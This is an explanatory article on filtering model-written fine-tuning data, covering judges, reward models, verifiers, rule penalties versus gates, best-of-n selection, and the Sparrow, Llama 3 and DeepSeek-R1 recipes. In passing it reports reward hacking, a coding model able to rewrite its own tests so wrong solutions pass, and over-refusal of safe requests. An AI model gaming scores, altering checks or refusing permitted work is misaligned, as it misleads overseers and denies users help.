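# Filtering synthetic fine-tuning data with model scores, rule penalties and best-of-n selection

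## How synthetic fine-tuning data are made and filtered

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a language model to reproduce finished answers to a set of prompts. SFT follows pre-training, the much larger stage in which the model learns to continue text from the web, books and other sources. A pre-trained model may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions, and SFT trains it to answer instead. In the early years of chat models, people had to write the answers. Language models now write many of them, but some are wrong, rambling or badly formatted, so developers filter them before training.

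In both stages, the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, writes the loss for one example as −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is all the text before it, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that token. Lowering the loss makes every token of the given answer more likely. Developers can start the sum at the first token of the answer, so that the model learns to write answers and not prompts. The formula doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, or true statements from false ones, so any quality control has to happen before training.

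Human-written answers are slow and expensive to collect, and little existing text is written as questions with answers. The problem is worse for agents, where one example may be a long record of searches and tool calls. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that carry out research tasks, describes two substitutes. In the first, a strong model writes examples to train a weaker one. In the second, a model trains on its own output, often over several rounds. Answers from the model being trained are called on-model data, and answers from a different model are called off-model data. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert says synthetic data spread because it is cheap and fast to produce, but that it worked only once models of GPT-4's class arrived, because Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough.

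### From a prompt to a training example

Suppose the prompt is a request for one short paragraph on how to descale a kettle. It might come from a log of user questions or an older instruction set. The simplest choice is to reuse every prompt from an earlier round of SFT, though Lambert warns in the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* that this can cause some overfitting.

A model then answers the kettle prompt several times, with enough randomness in the sampling to produce different answers, called candidates. One candidate says to boil water with vinegar, let it stand and rinse well, in a short paragraph. Another gives the same advice in a long, friendly bulleted list. A third recommends bleach in a single fluent paragraph. The last explains where limescale comes from but not how to remove it.

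Next, a scorer, which is any model that gives a candidate a number, grades all four answers. A good scorer will rank the two vinegar answers highest, and it may well score the list, which is longer, above the paragraph. The pipeline then applies rule checks, which are fixed tests of form or content. Here the rule requires one short paragraph, so the list fails. If the rule carries a penalty, the pipeline lowers the list's score, and the list could still win, whereas a gate removes the list whatever its score. The pipeline then selects one of the remaining answers, presumably the short vinegar paragraph, and pairs it with the prompt. That pair is used with thousands of others in an ordinary SFT run.

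Sampling takes the most compute. In Patel's example, drawing ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means generating a million answers to get 100,000 training examples. Some pipelines draw fewer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes drawing four candidates per query.

### What the checks detect and miss

The two main types of scorer are judges and reward models. A judge is a language model with written instructions or a rubric for grading. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a small judge, with 3.8 billion parameters, that grades answers from 1 (off-topic) to 5 (answers the query without padding). A reward model outputs a single number R for each answer, without using a rubric. Its developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The predicted probability that answer i beats answer j is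 usually σ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Both have the advantage that they can grade almost anything, but they only estimate quality. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an 11-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred answer in about 73% of held-out pairs for summarization and 70% for assistant dialogue, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer scorers are more accurate but still make the same type of error. Patel describes a reward model whose training pairs were all of high quality and differed mainly in formatting. Such pairs don't teach a model to recognize incoherence, so it may give top scores to well-formatted nonsense.

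A verifier checks a candidate against something known, by matching its final number to the answer key or running its code against tests. It does not rely on subjective judgement, so a persuasive style does not affect the result. But it cannot check responses to the kettle prompt, which has no answer key, and even in mathematics it usually checks only the final answer. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, models given the correct answer in advance often wrote faulty reasoning but still produced the correct answer. A final-answer verifier would accept these responses. The *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* pipeline tries to screen out lucky guesses by favouring queries on which the retained candidates agree. This helps remove answers that are right by chance, but it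 does not catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

When there is no answer key, some developers have a model judge the solutions instead. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a model that checks its own solutions in three stages. It first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real question, then looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and finally decides whether the answer fully solves the problem. The pipeline repeats each stage a set number of times and accepts a solution only if every check passes. This guards against erratic verdicts but doesn't catch errors the model consistently misses.

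Rule checks take the least computation. A script can measure length, detect the language, check for a required format or search for a banned phrase, and it gives the same result every time. These checks don't test whether a response is true, so the bleach paragraph passes the one-paragraph rule.

Because the checks miss different problems, it makes sense to combine them. Some direct evidence for this comes from *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), which compares a filter that rejects samples with claims the source text does not support with a filter on reward scores. The two rejected largely different samples, so using only one would have let through most of what the other caught.

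### Three selection rules

Once every candidate has its final score, a pipeline can keep the best candidate for each prompt, which is best-of-n selection. It can keep every candidate above a threshold, as the *FineInstructions* pipeline does with its cut-off of 4 out of 5. Or it can combine the two and keep the best candidate only if its score is above the threshold.

The choice matters most for prompts whose candidates are all poor. Plain best-of-n returns a candidate unless gates have already removed them all, so a hard prompt stays in the training set with a bad answer. Under either threshold rule, the prompt drops out of the set and becomes a lost prompt. A pass-or-fail verifier normally works as a threshold too, because pipelines keep only correct answers and drop the prompt when there are none.

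Lambert gives an example with five prompts, four candidates each and scores between 0.2 and 0.9. Taking the best candidate per prompt yields one training example for each prompt, although the fifth prompt's best score is only 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall yields two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth. This second method amounts to applying a threshold that depends on the scores in the batch.

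Thresholds on reward model scores require care because training does not strictly fix what a score such as 0.6 means from one prompt to the next. The training formula above contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it needs only the ranking within a prompt. A written scale gives a judge's scores a more consistent meaning across prompts, at least in theory.

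### Why the field calls it rejection sampling

Generating candidates, discarding those that fail selection and fine-tuning on the rest is usually called rejection sampling. In statistics, where the term comes from, it has a more exact meaning. A statistician wants random draws from a target distribution Q but can only draw from a simpler distribution P. The statistician finds a constant M such that M·P(y) is at least Q(y) for every y, draws a y from P, and accepts it with probability Q(y) / (M·P(y)). The accepted draws then follow Q exactly. Acceptance has to be random so that even draws with a low acceptance probability are sometimes kept, at the rate Q requires.

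Best-of-n selection has no such random step, and its result depends on n, since more candidates push the winner further towards whatever the scorer favours. Liu and colleagues connect the two procedures by setting as the target the original model's distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how far to trust the reward model. Each candidate is then accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. Nearly every candidate is accepted when β is very large, and only the highest-scoring one is accepted as β approaches zero. Best-of-n is therefore the extreme case of complete trust in the scorer, which Liu and colleagues object to because it invites reward hacking, meaning answers that earn a high score without being good.

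The name "rejection sampling" fits much better when a verifier checks the answers. Yao and colleagues define the target as the model's own distribution over chains of reasoning, given that the chain ends in the correct answer. The acceptance probability then reduces to the probability that a particular chain leads to that answer, which is close to 0 or 1 because a finished chain nearly always determines its answer. Discarding the wrong solutions and keeping all the right ones is therefore very nearly textbook rejection sampling.

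### How it differs from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also samples and scores answers. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, each answer's score is its weight in the loss, and a bad answer can have a negative weight, which pushes the model away from it. The model also generates new answers after every update or every few updates, whereas rejection sampling typically gathers a large batch and trains on the selected answers as ordinary SFT data. The rejected answers provide no signal, so, as Patel points out, the model learns what to do more of but not what to avoid.

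Discarding rejected answers makes training more stable. The log-probability of a bad answer can fall without limit, so an objective that rewards lowering it has no maximum, and training on it can wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes this point and treats SFT on filtered answers as reward-weighted training with the negative examples removed. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective.

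Rejection sampling can also perform about as well as reinforcement learning. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with four answers per prompt. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks began at 23.6%. Rejection sampling raised it to 52.3%, compared with 52.5% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 56.3% for GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. Rejection sampling with two corrections borrowed from PPO reached 56.1%. Rejection sampling improved faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it, which the researchers attribute to a rapid loss of variety in the model's answers. The study's rejection sampling drew new answers from the updated model at every iteration, so it is closer to reinforcement learning than a pipeline that filters one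 large batch and trains once.

In the same experiments, reinforcement learning did markedly worse when it trained on prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong. GRPO avoids this because identical scores cancel out, so such prompts contribute nothing to training. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE to this side effect. It can therefore be right to discard a set of answers that are all wrong, although the model then gets no training on that problem.

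The procedure has no standard recipe. Lambert calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning, and notes that little has been published on how to choose the prompts or the reward model, or on why the method works as well as it does. There is no settled way to combine the signals, and in particular to decide when a broken rule should lower a candidate's score and when it should disqualify the candidate. It is also unclear how much harm is done by losing prompts that have no accepted candidate. Yao and colleagues point out that using a fixed number of candidates per prompt already tilts the accepted data towards easy problems.

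To test whether filtering improves the trained model, Lambert's companion code pairs each reward-selected training set with a randomly selected one. If the model trained on the reward-selected set is no better, the reward model or the candidates supplied no useful signal. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* reports that filtering samples and repairing the rejected ones improved the fine-tuned model, but that the size of the model that wrote the answers mattered more.

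## Combining a score with rule penalties: a worked example

The simplest way to combine a scorer with rule checks is to subtract a fixed amount for each broken rule:

S(y) = m(y) − Σₖ wₖ vₖ(y)

The variable y is a candidate, and m(y) is its model score. The term vₖ(y) is 1 if the candidate breaks rule k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the penalty for breaking that rule. Best-of-n selection uses S instead of m(y), and the winner passes if its S is at least the threshold.

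Suppose a judge gives scores out of 10 to four candidate answers to the same prompt. Candidate A is too long, D has a broken format, and B and C break no rules. The table shows the combined scores with a format penalty of 3.0 and two possible length penalties.

| Candidate | Judge's score | Broken rule | S with length penalty 1.0 | S with length penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | Length | 8.0 | 8.5 |
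| B | 8.2 | None | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| C | 7.5 | None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| D | 9.4 | Format | 6.4 | 6.4 |

B wins with a length penalty of 1.0, but A wins if the penalty is 0.5. The switch comes at 0.8, the gap between the judge's scores for A and B. A candidate that breaks one rule beats a clean one whenever its lead in the judge's score is larger than the penalty for that rule. D would beat B if the format penalty were below 1.2.

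If the combined score must also be at least 8.5, a length penalty of 1.0 causes the prompt to be dropped, because the best score is B's 8.2. With a penalty of 0.5, A scores exactly 8.5 and the prompt stays, but with an answer that is too long. B, the best clean answer, is below the threshold either way, so raising the length penalty here shrinks the training set without giving a cleaner answer.

SFT doesn't use the combined score after selection. If A wins, the model trains on it at full weight, even though A lost half a point for length. The penalty therefore affects training only if it changes which candidate wins or whether the winner passes the threshold. In reinforcement learning, the penalty stays in the reward, so a long answer continues to get a lower reward than an equally good short one. Most published formulas come from reinforcement learning or from reranking, where a system samples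 several answers and shows the user the best one, so their penalty sizes don't carry over directly to SFT selection.

### Penalties and gates

Gates on length and format would remove A and D before any comparison, and B would win, as it does with penalties of 1.0 and 3.0. Gates and penalties give different results when a candidate that breaks a rule still has the highest score after its penalty, or when every candidate breaks a rule.

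On a scale from 0 to 10, any penalty above 10 ranks every violator below every clean candidate, so plain best-of-n keeps a violator only when a prompt has no clean candidates. Suppose the length penalty is 11 and all the candidates for a prompt are too long, with judge's scores between 7.0 and 9.0. Their combined scores run from −4.0 to −2.0, and best-of-n keeps the one at −2.0. A gate would remove them all, and the prompt would be lost. Adding a threshold of zero or more to the combined score would also lose the prompt, since no violator can score above −1.

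The fallback makes sense only for some rules. An answer twenty words over the limit may be worth keeping if the prompt is hard, but one in a format that the receiving software can't read is probably worse than no example.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, use a formula with penalties of this size. Their system, ReVeR, writes a rubric for each prompt. Some of its criteria are hard rules, meaning explicit requirements such as a word limit, and an answer gets 1 for meeting a hard rule and 0 for breaking it. The others are principles, such as vivid language, which the judge grades from 0 to 100. With |P| standing for the number of principles, the total is

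S = Σ (hard-rule scores) + Σ (principle scores) / (101·|P|)

The second term can't exceed 100/101, while each hard rule is worth 1. An answer that meets one more hard rule therefore always ranks higher, even if it scores zero on every principle and the other answer scores 100. The principles only affect the order of answers that meet the same number of hard rules. All hard rules count equally, so exceeding a word limit lowers the score as much as leaving out something the user explicitly asked for. To avoid miscounting, the judge can run a short Python program to check requirements such as length.

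Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had already divided criteria into hard rules and principles in *OpenRubrics*. Their judge picks the better of two answers without scoring either, so there is no explicit penalty. Both groups used their systems to rank answers and to train models on the resulting preferences or rewards, not to choose SFT answers for an assistant. Liu and Wang did filter SFT data for ReVeR's own rubric writer and judge. A stronger model wrote a rubric and graded two answers separately, and Liu and Wang kept the example only if the answer already known to be preferred got the higher total. About 73% of 41,388 examples passed.

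In reinforcement learning, a gate is often a fixed low reward. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, describes a reward of −0.5 for any run that hits the token limit before finishing. A finished run gets its rubric score, minus 0.6 if the model left out its reasoning. So a finished run with no reasoning and a rubric score below 0.1 gets a lower reward than a run that never finished. An SFT pipeline can avoid this problem by discarding unfinished answers.

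Strict gates can bias training. *DLER* (2025) reports that in reinforcement learning, a hard cut-off on length can leave all 16 sampled answers to a prompt with zero reward, which tilts training towards shorter, easier prompts. An SFT pipeline has the same problem when a gate removes every candidate for a prompt.

### Multiplying, subtracting and gating in Sparrow

DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow used model scores, rule penalties and best-of-n selection at different stages. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They trained a preference model to predict which response people would choose and a rule model to estimate the probability that Sparrow had followed each rule.

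For reranking, Sparrow produced eight responses, four from memory and four using web search results, and showed the user the one with the highest value of

R = [e^p / (e^p + e^a)] × (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n)

where p is the preference model's score for the response, a is that model's average score on validation data, and rᵢ is the probability that the response follows rule i. The first factor is 0.5 for an average response and approaches 1 for a much better one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

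The n-th root makes the product much less strict, since without it a single factor near zero would bring the whole score close to zero. Suppose all 23 rules are in the product, and a response has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the rest. The second factor is then 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. This response still beats an average one that breaks no rules if its preference score is about 0.45 above average, a lead at which the preference model predicts that people will choose it only 61% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each rule carries a penalty of −log(rᵢ)/n, so adding a rule to the list reduces the penalty for breaking any of the others.

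For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues subtracted:

R = preference score + average rule score − (βT + γ·invalid)

T is the length of the response in tokens, and "invalid" is 1 if the format is wrong. β is much smaller than 1 and γ is much larger than 1, so each token lowers the score slightly, while a broken format outweighs almost any gain in quality. These terms serve the same purposes as the length and format penalties in the worked example, but the length penalty now increases gradually with length.

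The researchers used a gate to select SFT data. In some conversations, paid participants tried to provoke Sparrow into breaking a particular rule. The researchers trained on Sparrow's responses from these conversations only if the participants rated the dialogue at least "good" and found no broken rule. They also trained on the preferred responses from ordinary comparisons. People made these decisions, not the two models, and the study doesn't compare the gate with a penalty. The final system, trained with reinforcement learning, broke the targeted rule in 8% of the probing conversations, but that result reflects the whole pipeline and is weak evidence for any one formula.

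### How the scorer's scale changes a penalty

If developers multiply every score by a positive constant c and leave the penalties unchanged, the effect on the ranking is the same as dividing every penalty by c, because c·m(y) − w and m(y) − w/c give the same order.

Suppose someone edits the judge's instructions so that it grades out of 100. The four scores become 90, 82, 75 and 94. With the penalties still at 1.0 and 3.0, A has 89, B has 82 and D has 91, so D wins despite its broken format. If the judge grades from 0 to 1 instead, the same penalties lower A to −0.1 and D to −2.06, below every clean answer. The rule-check code is unchanged and no error appears, so the developers may not notice until they read the selected answers.

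A penalty's effect can also change when the scale stays the same. If a new judge scores almost every answer between 8 and 9, a penalty of 1.0 is as large as the judge's whole effective range. Reward models are more prone to this problem because their scores have no fixed limits. If a retrained reward model predicts the same preferences with more confidence, its scores will be further apart, which weakens every penalty. Adding a constant to every score affects selection only if there is a threshold.

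One remedy is to put the scores on a common scale before combining them. Because the preference and rule models had different output ranges, Glaese and colleagues subtracted a running mean from each model's scores and divided by a running standard deviation. A penalty of 1 then equals about one standard deviation of either score, even after someone replaces the underlying model.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, convert everything to a range from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average:

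R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

Here s_r is a rubric score, s_g is a judge's overall grade, and s_c is the share of coded rule checks that the answer passes. The weight α sets how much the overall grade counts. The judge grades out of 10, so without the conversion its grade would dominate the other two scores.

Because the check results are averaged, failing one check lowers R less when a prompt has more checks. With n checks, the drop is 1/(n(2 + α)). If α is 1, an answer loses 0.33 for failing the only check, but 0.07 for failing one of five.

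Weng and colleagues also measured what the coded checks add to a judge that already has a rubric. On RewardBench v2, which tests how well a scorer picks the better answer, the checks raised accuracy on precise instructions from 68.3% to 71.0% and made almost no difference on the rest of the test. When the researchers used the scores as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 49.9 on three benchmarks with the checks and 47.8 without. This is fairly good evidence that a script catches violations that a judge misses, although it comes from ranking and reinforcement learning, not SFT selection.

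### Fitting the penalties to examples

Developers can also choose the penalties by fitting them to answers whose proper order they already know. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added weighted rule terms:

R_total = R_rm + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

Most of the φᵢ are probabilities. A grader model reads the answer and estimates the probability that a simple statement about it is true, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer criticizes the user". An answer that may have broken a rule therefore receives only part of the penalty. The weights can be positive or negative, so the formula can reward good features as well as penalize bad ones.

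To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and an answer containing the forbidden content. For each pair of answers in which one should rank higher, the loss was

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

which is zero once the better answer is ahead by at least 1. The helpfulness model alone did not separate ideal refusals from forbidden content, and with the fitted rule terms the order was right. Since the fit includes the reward model's own scores, the weights come out at the right size for that model, and developers can refit them when they replace it. There are only about twenty features for each type of response, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and roughly 300 prompts per category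 were enough.

They also set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for forbidden content, and then tried multiplying the whole set by 10. Models trained with the hand-set weights generally refused more safe requests than those trained with the fitted weights, though they could also be safer. The model trained with the weights multiplied by 10 was about as safe as one trained on human safety labels and refused far fewer safe requests. Which weights are better therefore depends partly on how many needless refusals the developers will accept.

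In human evaluations of the largest models, the one trained with fitted rule terms avoided forbidden content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of safe requests without refusing. For the model trained on human safety labels, the figures were 100% and 84.7%. These results are for reinforcement learning, but the ideal answers from the fitting data also became SFT data. For that purpose, the rules served as a pass/fail check. The rule graders and some other filters checked each answer for the intended traits, and the pipeline sampled another if it failed. Retrying takes more computation but can keep a prompt that would otherwise be dropped. A model trained on this SFT data but without rule terms in its reinforcement learning became moderately safer, though less so than with the full method.

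### Penalties that grow with length

A length rule that is either kept or broken charges the same for one word too many as for a thousand. A penalty can instead rise with each extra character. The best-known recent example is in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 medical tasks written by physicians. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, give the adjusted score as

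s = r − 0.0147 × (ℓ − 2000) / 500

where r is the rubric score, with a maximum of 1, and ℓ is the length of the answer in characters. An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 0.06. Answers below 2,000 characters gain a little.

The benchmark uses this formula for evaluation, but Dai and colleagues also used it as a reward in reinforcement learning. During training they applied the length term only above 2,000 characters, which removed the bonus for very short answers. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a penalty for outputs that are too short can give an empty page a higher reward than half a page of text, presumably because an empty page has no other errors to penalize. For short outputs, the OCRia-1 reward uses only a gate, which multiplies the content scores and so reduces or removes them. Outputs that are too long get both the gate and a penalty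 that rises linearly to a maximum.

The size of the penalty per character can decide which answer wins. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, applies the same kind of adjustment to an older test, HealthBench Hard, but at 2.7 times the rate per character. KMed-31B's answers on that test average about 4,100 characters, so it loses roughly 16 points out of 100 and ends at 25.3. GPT-5.6-sol's answers average about 1,700 characters, so it gains about two points and ends at 41.2. Undoing the adjustment gives KMed-31B about 42 points and GPT-5.6-sol about 39, so the length term reversed their order.

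A penalty on length can also favour answers that leave out too much. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system that answers medical questions with several cooperating models, reports HealthBench Professional scores by answer length. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest mean score, 0.47, because they left out points that the rubric required. The mean was 0.68 for answers between 2,000 and 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. Above 5,000 characters, the penalty outweighed what the extra text earned. For SFT selection, a sensible starting point is to plot the scorer's output against length before choosing the penalty's slope.

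### Counting the same fault twice

A rule penalty is the right size only if the scorer has not already deducted for the same fault. If the judge's instructions mention conciseness, the judge might have given candidate A 9.6 for its content and then taken off 0.6 for length, giving the 9.0 in the table. The length rule then subtracts another 1.0, for a total deduction of 1.6. If the developers wanted to deduct only 1.0 in total for length, A should score 8.6 and beat B, but the double deduction lowers its score to 8.0 and it loses.

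With a judge, the easiest fix is to remove length from its instructions and leave it to the rule check. A reward model has no instructions to edit, but developers can estimate how it treats length by scoring short and long versions of the same answers.

Model scores are often higher for longer answers, in which case a length penalty corrects a bias and doesn't duplicate part of the score. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly during training without a length penalty while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, which the researchers treat as reward hacking. With the penalty, reasoning and answers both grew at a reasonable pace, and the answers stayed shorter.

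In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), by contrast, a length penalty hurt the model's performance. The penalty started at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero by 16,000. Reinforcement learning without the penalty raised the model's CL-bench score from 22.8 to 24.6, but with the penalty the score ended at 20.9, below where it started. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged long reasoning on tasks that needed many steps. An SFT pipeline that keeps written reasoning in its training examples could make the same mistake. Counting only the length of the final answer would be safer.

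Rules can also duplicate each other. A pipeline with separate rules for padding, repetition and excess length may penalize a rambling answer three times for the same fault.

### Rating data with and without rules

*Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules* (Li, Gao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) provides some evidence on overlapping rules. It compares two ways of rating data, scoring it against a list of rules and asking a model for one overall grade. Each rule is a criterion that a language model scores from 0 to 1, and the pipeline averages these scores without penalties or gates. The data were passages from SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, rather than candidate answers to prompts.

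For each domain, GPT-4 proposed 50 rules and Llama 3 8B scored 10,000 passages on each. If two rules produced similar scores for the same passages, the researchers treated them as overlapping. A random procedure that favours dissimilar items then picked ten rules with little overlap. Llama 3 8B rated a million passages on those ten, and the pipeline drew 20,000 of them for training, with higher-rated passages more likely to be chosen. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B for film-review sentiment (IMDB) and medicine, and Llama 3 8B for mathematics and code. The table gives average benchmark scores.

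| Training data | IMDB | Medicine | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.5 | 26.2 | 38.2 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 random passages | 43.9 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Selected by one overall grade | 51.1 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
| Selected by four general, hand-written rules | 47.7 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 43.1 |
| Selected by ten low-overlap rules | 53.5 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

The ten low-overlap rules beat the single grade by 1.9 to 2.7 points in every domain. In every domain, the four hand-written rules, which came from an earlier project and were not domain-specific, did worse than no rules. So rules helped only when they were well chosen. The gains are also modest, and the medical scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

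In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from five human annotators on 300 examples per domain. Sets of rules that overlapped more tended to give less accurate ratings, and accuracy fell when a set had very few or very many rules. Fine-tuning on data rated with all 50 rules also gave worse results than fine-tuning on data rated with the ten. These results suggest checking how often the same candidates fail both rules in a pair before giving each rule a full penalty in a combined score.

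None of these studies compares subtracting penalties with gating for selecting SFT data. A fair test would select answers from one pool of candidates, once with penalties and once with gates, and train the same model on each set. It would also have to account for the gated set being smaller, since gates drop prompts that penalties would keep. Without such a test, the choice depends on how harmful it would be for the model to learn from an answer that breaks the rule.

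## Published laboratory recipes: Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and later reports

Meta's Llama 3 report, from July 2024, and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1 report, from January 2025, explain in some detail how each company chose its SFT data. Both companies relied on gates and had models rewrite some of the answers, and Meta also used best-of-n selection. Neither report describes subtracting rule penalties from a score to select answers for SFT. Later reports from 2025 and 2026 still describe many of the same steps.

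### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta collected new human preferences for its reward model, fine-tuned the language model on selected answers, and then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta trained the reward model on comparisons in which annotators found one answer clearly better than the other. Sometimes annotators also edited the better answer, which added a third answer ranked above both.

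To make SFT data, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt its annotators had written. The answers usually came from the best model of the previous round, or from a model that was best at a particular skill. Meta then used best-of-n selection, keeping the answer with the highest reward model score, and mentions no minimum score at this step.

In later rounds, Meta added instructions about tone, style and formatting before sampling. For code, these instructions produced more comments and clearer variable names. Adding such instructions reduces the need for penalties, because more candidates already have the right form before scoring.

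For languages other than English, a filter before the reward model checked that each answer matched the language and script of its prompt. For example, a Hindi question written in Latin letters should not get an answer in Devanagari.

Meta also cleaned the data with rules. Answers from early rounds contained too many emojis and exclamation points, so scripts removed or altered those examples. Meta also identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced the share of examples that contained them. A gate or penalty on single answers cannot reproduce this quota on the whole dataset, because each apology may be appropriate on its own even when too many answers apologize.

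Next, the reward model and Llama 3 itself rated the quality of each example. The reward model's rating counted as high if it was in the top quarter of scores. Llama 3 graded general English answers on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and code on a two-point scale, and only full marks counted as high. The two often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either rated it high, because this combination had the best recall on an internal test set, meaning that it missed the fewest good examples. Accepting either rating can never miss more good examples than using one scorer alone, but it also keeps every bad example that either scorer wrongly rates high. Meta doesn't say how many bad examples it kept.

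Meta also rated difficulty, partly by having a model count the intentions in a prompt. It then grouped similar conversations, sorted each group by quality times difficulty, and worked down the list, keeping only examples that weren't too similar to those already kept. This ordering favours hard prompts, but only among similar examples. If both ratings ran from 1 to 3, a fair answer to a hard prompt (2 × 3) would rank above an excellent answer to an easy one (3 × 1).

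### Llama 3's code and mathematics data

Many answers to coding prompts mix text with code fragments that won't run on their own, so Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 as judges. The judge could give each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only answers with both points. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts.

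Meta responded by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed the same judge. It reports that this gave the best downstream performance but publishes no scores for the comparison. The revision also changed two things at once, by restoring hard prompts and improving their answers. Even so, this is one of the few laboratory reports that describe a filter making the trained model worse.

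Llama 3 generated a separate set of about a million coding dialogues in which it could repair failed solutions. Each solution went through a parser, a style checker and model-written tests. If it failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Only dialogues that eventually passed every check entered the SFT data. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected, so a filter without retries would have discarded them. The model could also change the tests after a failure, which could let a wrong solution through.

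Meta added these checks because training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on code answers that the model had generated had not helped and could make it worse. The smaller Llama 3 models improved when trained on answers from a larger model.

In mathematics, Meta filtered solutions by their final answers and had Llama 3 check whether the solutions were valid. It also trained reward models to find faulty intermediate steps. For harder prompts, it used a tree search, which explores many partial solutions and extends the promising ones. These prompts got more computation before any were discarded. Meta doesn't report how many prompts it still discarded.

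### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek started with R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero was good at mathematics and code, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a four-stage fix: SFT on a small dataset, reinforcement learning, SFT on a much larger dataset, and more reinforcement learning.

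For the small set, R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of several thousand prompts. DeepSeek kept the solutions with a correct final answer and a readable format, using rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then polished the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question where necessary.

The larger set contains 804,745 examples. Mathematics accounts for 395,285, code for 211,129, logic for 10,395, and science and engineering for 10,124. The remaining 177,812 are general tasks such as writing and role-play. DeepSeek sampled the reasoning answers from the model produced by the first reinforcement-learning stage. It then trained the original base model on the whole set. That model had never been through reinforcement learning, so it had to learn the new skills from the filtered examples.

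For each reasoning prompt, DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones. It checked correctness with rules where it could. For other prompts, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and had the model label the new answer correct or incorrect. The instructions required agreement with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion. The model didn't rank the answers that passed.

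DeepSeek also discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, so a correct solution could be discarded because of its layout. The company doesn't say how long a paragraph had to be to count as long, or how many answers each check removed.

For the general examples, DeepSeek reused part of the SFT data for DeepSeek-V3 and added software engineering tasks. For some tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote reasoning before the answer, and human annotators checked the results. Responses to simple messages such as "hello" included no reasoning.

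Making the SFT sets took only about 5,000 GPU hours, or 3% of the 147,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero, the SFT data and R1 together.

The table sorts the steps in both pipelines by type.

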